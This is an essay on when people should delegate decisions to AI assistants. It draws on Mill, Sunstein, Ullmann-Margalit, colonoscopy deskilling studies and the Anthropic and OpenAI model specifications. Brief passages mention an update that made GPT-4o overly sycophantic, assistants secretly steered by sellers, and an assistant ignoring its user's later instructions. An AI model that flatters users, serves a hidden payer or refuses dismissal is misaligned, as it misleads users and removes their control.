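A person saves the same time on her insurance whether or not she can dismiss the assistant, so the usual reasons for delegating don't support giving up the right to take a decision back. Keeping that right can also make delegation worthwhile at a much higher risk of steering. In the insurance example, she should refuse to delegate if she thinks the chance that the assistant is steered is above about 55%, and the limit is the same if she has to appoint it for ten years. If she could dismiss a steered assistant after one bad year, trying one would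 be worthwhile up to a chance of about 93%. If she took five years to notice the steering, the limit would be about 71%.

People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit discuss people who fear temptation and rule out certain options in advance, and they cite cooling-off periods for purchases and compulsory payments into social security as legal versions of this. A gambler might tell his AI assistant to block betting payments for a year, even if he later pleads with it to stop. He knows how he has behaved in the past, and the block is narrow and temporary. A permanent handover of every decision is neither narrow nor temporary, and it is hard to name the temptation it would guard against.

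### Slavery, votes, religion and marriage

Sunstein accepts in *Choosing Not to Choose* that some choices not to choose look like giving up freedom itself. His extreme case is a person who sells himself into slavery. He also mentions people who would formally delegate their vote, or let someone else decide their religious convictions or whom they marry. He thinks people perhaps can't give away choices this central to their lives. He finds it hard to say which choices are this central, but he doesn't think that even a fairly large number of them would amount to a general objection to delegating.

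In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. He thinks people should make their own choices because a person's choice is evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable, and because he will generally do best if he can pursue his good in his own way. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. His staying a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

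John Stuart Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people aren't the best judges of their own interests when they try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. He thought their judgement deserves deference when it rests on present experience and they can reverse it if experience proves it wrong.

Critics have found Mill's argument too strong. Having a child or enlisting in an army also removes some later choices, and a climber who dies on a mountain loses all of his. Mill acknowledged that life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, but he didn't say where a limit becomes a surrender. Selling oneself into slavery also doesn't erase the evidence of the original choice, since a man who does it to pay for his daughter's operation may know exactly what he is doing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian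 philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) held that a free system would allow such a sale. In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg (1971) gave a reason for refusing to permit it that doesn't depend on Mill's. Courts would have great trouble establishing that anyone had chosen slavery voluntarily, and mistakes would be terrible, so the state may presume that nobody has.

Feinberg's reason applies well to a permanent handover of nearly everything to an AI. Nobody has spent decades living under such an arrangement, so it is doubtful that anyone asking for one understands what they are asking for. Mill's reason applies too. His argument depends on whether the person can leave, not on how well she is treated, so it holds even if the assistant serves her faithfully and is much more like a guardian than a slave owner. Her keeping the assistant from year to year is some evidence that it suits her only if she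 can dismiss it.

Mill held that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. This remedy is harder to apply to software. If a court refuses to enforce such a contract, the person can walk away, but an assistant told to ignore its user's later instructions can keep doing so without a court's help. To prevent this, companies would have to be required to build assistants that users can always dismiss.

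Voting is different because a person could well approve, on reflection, of giving her vote away. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a bad choice does her almost no harm, while studying the candidates takes an evening. By the rule of minimising decision and error costs, she should delegate. Sunstein suggests that such delegation is forbidden partly because it would undermine the voting system by creating a collective action problem. If a million people left their votes to one assistant, whoever trained it would control a million votes. The strongest objection therefore comes from everyone's interest in fair elections, and an assistant that followed only her reflective intent might have no reason to refuse.

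A person can't delegate religious belief in the ordinary sense, since an AI assistant could choose which services she attends but not what she believes. But some people hand over a great deal for religious reasons. Catholic monks and nuns vow to obey a superior in many matters that other adults decide for themselves. Canon law requires a novitiate of at least a year and then at least three years of temporary vows before they can take permanent ones. Their choice counts against the claim that no reflective person would give up control of most of her life. Still, a monk values obedience as part of a religious life, which is a very different reason from wanting to avoid paperwork.

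In many arranged marriages, parents or a matchmaker do the searching and the couple can refuse. An AI assistant might search better than a relative, but a woman deciding whether to marry a man would also need to know how she feels in his company, and no delegate can find that out for her.

### Decisions that change the person who judges them

A marriage can also change what a person wants, so that she later judges the marriage by different standards. Ullmann-Margalit discusses such decisions in *Big Decisions* (2005). She suggests that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large.

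Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways in which people's lives take a new direction. A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will change her at the core, and the alternative she rejected stays on her mind. Having a child or emigrating might be examples. A person converts when something overwhelms her, as in the story of Saul on the road to Damascus, and the other path stops being a real option for her. A person drifts when she makes a series of small decisions and sees only in retrospect that they added up to a big one.

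Opting is a problem for decision theory because the theory ranks options by a person's existing preferences. Someone considering adoption may think the sleepless nights outweigh the joys, but after adopting she may value being a parent so much that the balance reverses. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021), which covers Ullmann-Margalit's work and the philosopher L. A. Paul's on transformative choices, discusses whether the decision should rest on the values she has when she makes it, those of her possible future selves, or some compromise between them.

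Growing reliance on AI mostly resembles drifting. A woman lets the assistant sort her messages, then answer the dull ones, then pay the bills. Telling it "Run my finances from now on" looks more like opting, since she decides it deliberately, but she considers it a middle-sized decision and can undo it tomorrow. The few users who required Claude to call them "Master" are hard to classify, though someone who suddenly came to regard an AI as an authority on everything would resemble a convert.

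The German abstract of Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* translates "drifting" as "Getriebenwerden" (being driven), which suits some cases better. For example, the owner of a small firm who hands her pricing to an AI because her competitors have done so is being pushed, and she may know it.

Drifting may also be a way to avoid the agony of a big decision. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, consider why such decisions are agonising, and people who put them off or split them into smaller ones spare themselves some of that agony. A person who drifts never faces the whole question, so her reflective intent about the whole may never come up. If the assistant asked her at each step, she could sincerely say yes each time.

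If asked at the end, she might say yes again, because by then she no longer takes an interest in money. This later approval counts for something. Parents' love for a child also comes from having the child, and we don't dismiss it for that reason. But a parent knows more about raising children after ten years, whereas someone who has delegated her finances for ten years may know less about money. She would then be a worse judge of how well the assistant serves her, so her later contentment deserves less weight than the parent's. A handover is easier to justify if she would approve of it both before and after, as she probably would with the insurance renewal.

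### Whether people can still take a decision back

Whether people become worse judges after relying on AI is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected polyps. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

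Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before.

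A fall that large would matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The second group of patients was slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment accounted for age only by whether patients were above or below 60. The centres were also busier. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more people off the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the workload could explain the result, in a comment to the Science Media Centre in Britain that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished.

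One of the study's figures supports this caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. Trials elsewhere have mostly found that such systems raise detection. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up the difference, or perhaps the patients or the pace of work had changed. The fall was also greatest at the centres that had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

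*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and treated it as an early signal. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

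| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high, but the interval (0.76 to 1.12) includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination, because the three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase. These doctors might have been expected to improve with practice over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases. The AI may have kept them from learning, but nobody can tell without a comparison group that never used it.

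In the Polish trial, doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others, while in the Norwegian trial Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after removing the AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. If the loss is temporary, someone who takes a decision back might do it badly at first and then recover.

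That is limited reassurance, because these doctors kept steering the camera and judging what they saw, and the AI only pointed things out. The woman who hands over her finances stops practising altogether, so she could lose more skill, if she had much to begin with. The design of the software matters too. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who learned to stitch wounds with AI guidance still outperformed the others when they worked without it. A finance assistant that explained its choices might teach her something, but she would have to read the explanations, which is the kind of work she wanted to stop doing.

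Some people may have no earlier skill to recover. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught them. The woman's daughter might grow up without ever comparing two policies. She could dismiss the assistant at any time, but taking back her insurance decisions would mean learning a job she had never done. The paper also describes "mis-skilling", for instance when doctors drop a correct judgement after wrong advice from an AI. This affects the skill of judging a delegate, because even someone who can still choose a plan may give in when the assistant disagrees, and then the power to overrule it does her little good.

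To take a decision back, people also need a way to make it without AI. If most households used assistants, insurers might stop publishing policies that a person can read, and human advisers might retire without being replaced. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own argument. The colonoscopy studies are relevant to only part of one step, the loss of meaningful agency, and give no evidence that lost abilities can't return.

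Mill's argument becomes more relevant as it gets harder for a person to stop relying on an AI assistant. He thought that a slave's remaining a slave is no evidence that he is content, because he can't leave. Someone who is legally free to stop using the assistant, but has forgotten how to manage without it and has nobody else to ask, is in a much milder version of that position. Her continuing to use it is still some evidence that she is content with it, but weaker evidence than it was in the first year.

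### A rule made in advance

A series of small handovers, each reasonable, can leave people unable to take back control of their decisions. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that even the small steps they recommend can add up to harm, and note that psychologists have linked such steps with both steady success and recurrent error.

The earlier example of 20 areas assumed that every handover did the same harm. Suppose instead that each still saves the woman $200 a year, but that the total harm to her judgement grows with the square of the number of areas she hands over. The harm is $10 a year for one area, $40 for two, $1,000 for ten and $4,000 for twenty (invented figures). Each of the first ten handovers leaves her better off, and after ten she is $1,000 a year ahead. The eleventh leaves her $10 a year worse off than she was after ten, which she would never notice. After twenty, the harm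 cancels everything she saves.

Deciding case by case works badly here because the eleventh handover feels just like the tenth. The remedy in the 1999 essay is a rule adopted in advance. A former smoker, for example, may forbid himself even one late-night cigarette, since one does little harm but the habit does a lot. The woman could likewise decide how many areas to keep before she starts handing them over. She needn't get the number exactly right, because in this example stopping anywhere between five and fifteen handovers would leave her at least $750 a year ahead.

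She could also make a rule to stay in practice, such as choosing her own insurance plan every third year. In the earlier example, choosing for herself costs $35 more than using a sound delegate if she is in practice and $255 more if she isn't. Doing it every third year would cost her an average of about $12 to $85 a year, depending on how much she forgets in between. In return, she could compare the assistant's choices with her own and would have a better chance of noticing if a seller was steering it.

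A person's rule against handing over decisions binds her later self, who may have different values and better information. Mill's objection to settling the distant future irrevocably therefore applies to the rule as much as to a handover. If her eyesight fails at 70, a rule that she must read her own policies would be cruel. She should be able to change the rule, but perhaps only after a month's delay, so that she can't drop it on impulse one evening while doing her taxes.

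## How an assistant could recognise a considered request

A rule made in advance helps the woman only if she thinks to make one. Most requests reach an assistant without such a rule, so it has to judge from a few clues whether the person has thought about what she is asking for.

A clue is useful if it turns up more often in considered requests than in hasty ones. Suppose half of all requests like hers are considered, and 60% of the considered ones state a limit, such as "only bills under $200", compared with 20% of the hasty ones (the numbers are invented). A request with a limit then has a 75% chance of being considered, compared with 33% for a request without one. The limit helps, but one in four requests that state one would still be hasty.

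A spending limit misleads more often as a sign of a considered request if the user didn't choose it herself. When a set-up screen suggests "$200 a bill" and she presses "accept", the figure reflects the designer's thinking. A missing limit can also mislead, because people leave a lot unsaid. If she has one bank account and three bills, "run my finances" is a narrower request than it sounds.

### Moods, reasons and repetition

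Possible signs that someone is tired, such as the hour, her typing mistakes, or a remark that she can't face the paperwork, are a poor reason to doubt that her request is considered, because the evidence for decision fatigue is weak. People also tend to ask for help with paperwork when it is in front of them, so even considered requests will often come on evenings when they are tired.

Distress probably matters when judging whether a request is considered, because it often follows an event and may pass. A man who asks an assistant to take over everything in the week after his wife's death may want help only until the worst is over. Or he may need it for years because she always paid the bills. The assistant can't tell which, but it can offer an arrangement that ends after three months. However, detecting distress means monitoring moods that people may never have agreed to share.

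The reasons a person gives are better evidence. If the woman mentions that she tried an accountant and found him too expensive, she has evidently compared at least two options. But the assistant sees only what she types. She might have discussed the idea with her sister for a month and then written a single sentence. Fluent people can also produce reasons for something they decided a minute ago. An assistant that took reasons as proof of reflection would trust graduates more than people writing in a second language, whose requests may be just as considered.

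The most reliable sign is probably that the person repeats the request at a calmer time. If she asks on a bad Tuesday night and again on a calm Saturday morning, her mood on Tuesday can't explain both requests. Seven requests on seven bad evenings are much weaker evidence, because the same mood could explain them all. Once she has what she asked for, she has no reason to ask again, so the assistant can't count her silence as a repeated request. It would have to raise the matter itself, and her answer may depend on how it asks, since a question like "Shall I carry on saving you time?" encourages a yes.

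The assistant could also propose a date for reviewing the arrangement and see whether she accepts. Agreeing is easy, so suppose 90% of people with considered requests accept and 80% of people with hasty ones do. If the assistant starts out thinking that her request is equally likely to be considered or hasty, her accepting raises the probability that it is considered from 50% to only 53%, while her refusing lowers it to 33%. Even a refusal may only mean that she doesn't want another appointment. The date is more useful as a safeguard, because it limits how long a hasty request can last.

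These signs overlap. Someone who sets limits has probably compared alternatives too, so an assistant that treated each sign as separate evidence would become too confident. A badly misinformed person could also show all of the signs. For example, she could think calmly about an assistant for a month without knowing that the insurer is paying it.

### The cost of checking

An assistant could learn more by asking, but every question is another decision for someone who wanted fewer. Too many questions can also make the answers worthless. OpenAI (2025) warns in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that users who repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically. OpenAI gives no data for this, but it is plausible given how people click through cookie notices.

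Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions a month and two of them are mistakes. If it asks about all 100 and the woman reads one question in ten, she catches 0.2 mistakes a month on average. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, which include three-quarters of the mistakes, and she reads nine in ten, she catches 1.35. Asking fewer questions would then protect her better, provided the assistant can tell which actions are risky.

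It can also combine its questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a short list, including the dates, the hotel's area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. The woman could approve a similar list for her finances in a minute. It would cover which accounts the assistant may use, the largest payment it may make alone, and the date when the arrangement ends.

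Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to ask anything that evening. It could pay the phone bill at once and leave the mortgage until Saturday, which would give her most of the relief she wanted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. The acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

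This is very close to reflective intent, and it allows for delegation, since people can endorse relying on an AI. It doesn't describe how Claude should find out what someone would endorse. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable. Anthropic sets some bounds on that judgement. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should consider a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own life.

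OpenAI's October 2025 version relied more on explicit agreement. Before an assistant acts on a complex task, it must agree with the user on which goals it may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop to ask. Every agreement must have a time limit, after which the assistant does nothing more until the user confirms a new agreement. The assistant may not go beyond what they agreed, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. It may politely object to a request that seems bad for the user, but it should respect her final decision.

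OpenAI added the rules on agreed scope in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A month later it added a section that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section addresses dependence on the assistant for companionship, but not for practical tasks such as paying the bills.

The two approaches could lead to different behaviour. Suppose the woman once told her assistant that she wanted to get better with money. She has since approved a clear agreement covering all her finances, and renewed it every six months without reading it. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant has valid permission and could carry on, perhaps after mentioning its concern. Under Anthropic's approach, her earlier wish counts against this reliance, and Claude would have more reason to raise the issue or to explain its choices as it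 goes.

They differ less on whether the assistant should do more than she asked. If she hands over only her bills and it notices that her insurance is a bad deal, OpenAI requires it to get her approval before switching. Similarly, Anthropic says that if a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. An assistant could follow both companies' approaches by acting only within a clear agreement and occasionally considering whether she would still endorse it. That would be better than relying only on the agreement, which she may have made carelessly, or only on a guess about what she would endorse on reflection, which may be wrong.

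In a later update on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and revised its guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Written policies are also weak evidence of what assistants do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant would be especially bad at recognising considered requests, because it would tend to treat every request as considered.

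### Preparing an agent for medical decisions

People sometimes think carefully about a delegate before they need one. In advance care planning, a person records what treatment she would want if she became too ill to decide, and she may appoint someone to speak for her. Relatives acting as proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research that Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) cite in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built an AI agent for this role and asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to prepare it to act for them. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to speak for them.

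Each participant first told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which doctors use when a patient's heart stops. The scenarios ranged from a patient with a treatable infection to one with weeks to live whose relatives disagree. Participants recorded their own choice before they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Afterwards they said whether they agreed and what it had missed, and the agent used their answers in making its next recommendation.

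Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (87%), but this overstates how well the agent predicted their choices. In nine of those 65 cases, it had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. It matched their first choice in 56 cases (75%). Based on the published choices, a rule that ignored the person and gave CPR in only one of the five scenarios, the treatable infection, would have matched 52. Much of the agreement therefore probably came from the scenarios rather than from the agent's knowledge of the person.

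The nine changes of mind may have happened because the agent's reasons helped people see what they wanted, or because people deferred to a confident explanation. One participant felt the agent had helped her in the first way, saying it gave her words for her feelings. Nobody asked the participants again a week later, so we can't tell which explanation is right. An assistant that wants to know whether a request is considered should follow the study's order and ask what the person wants before it offers its own view.

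Several participants wanted to plan before a crisis. One recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. His story is a good reason to give calm instructions more weight than distressed ones. But calm preferences also changed. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference during a single workshop, and two pointed out that medical advances could make a decision out of date. Such a plan needs regular review while the person still has capacity, because she can't take it back afterwards.

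Agreeing with the agent also didn't mean wanting it to decide. One man agreed with it in four scenarios and still thought that a bot couldn't make such a painful decision. Another participant would have trusted it over her doctor, and perhaps over relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. No one appointed the agent, and 15 people in single workshops can't show how common either view is. Still, they did much more than make a one-sentence request. They stated priorities, tried the agent on cases, and corrected it. The woman could similarly give her assistant last year's insurance renewal and see which plan it would have bought.

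### Soap, a pension and a vote

How much evidence of reflection an assistant needs depends on which decisions it would be taking over. It can read a request literally, as an instruction to carry out at once, or reflectively, as a clue to what the person would want after thinking about it.

| Request | Literal reading | Reflective reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep us stocked with household goods" | Reorder whatever runs low | Reorder, but delay an order that would overdraw the account |
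| "Take over my retirement savings" | Move everything tonight | Keep contributions going, list accounts and fees, and ask again in a month |
| "Decide how I should vote" | Send a list of names | Ask what matters to her and show how the candidates compare |

For household goods, the literal and reflective readings are almost the same. The request has a natural limit, and a mistake costs about $20 and means returning the item. If the woman has bought the same soap every six weeks for three years, her purchases are a kind of repeated request. It hardly matters whether she was tired or had compared alternatives, and answering a question would be more trouble for her than most of the errors it prevented. A reflective assistant would differ from a literal one mainly when her circumstances change. For example, it would stop buying nappies when the child no longer needs them, while a literal one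 would continue. Agreeing on a single monthly spending cap would be enough.

The retirement request needs more care. Suppose she sends it on the evening after share prices fall sharply. She may be asking because the fall upset her. She hasn't said whether the assistant may withdraw money or only choose funds, and she hasn't mentioned simpler options, such as a target-date fund, which shifts from shares to safer investments as retirement approaches. If her $100,000 is in funds that charge one percentage point too much, a month's delay costs her about $83. If moving an old pension would lose her a guarantee worth $20,000, the delay is worth that cost as long as it has more than about a 0.4% chance of revealing the guarantee.

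If she asks again a month later, names the accounts, and agrees to a yearly review, the assistant should take over. If it kept looking for reasons to delay, it would be making her choose after she had considered the matter and would rather not.

Voting is the hardest of the three cases because the request can show every sign of reflection and still be troubling. Suppose she has asked for help at every local election for six years. She wants it only for minor offices such as the water board, she has tried reading the local paper, and she'll reconsider before the next election. Taking her request literally would fit what she wants on reflection, and she might well prefer a list of names to a comparison she won't read. An assistant could send both, since she can ignore the comparison or use it to catch a mistake.

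The remaining concern is that one assistant could influence a great many votes. OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". It's unclear whether the woman's request would do this, because without the list she might leave those parts of the ballot blank. A developer could reasonably decide, for the sake of other voters, that its assistant should compare candidates but never choose between them. The assistant should then give her that reason rather than tell her she hadn't thought it through, which would be untrue.
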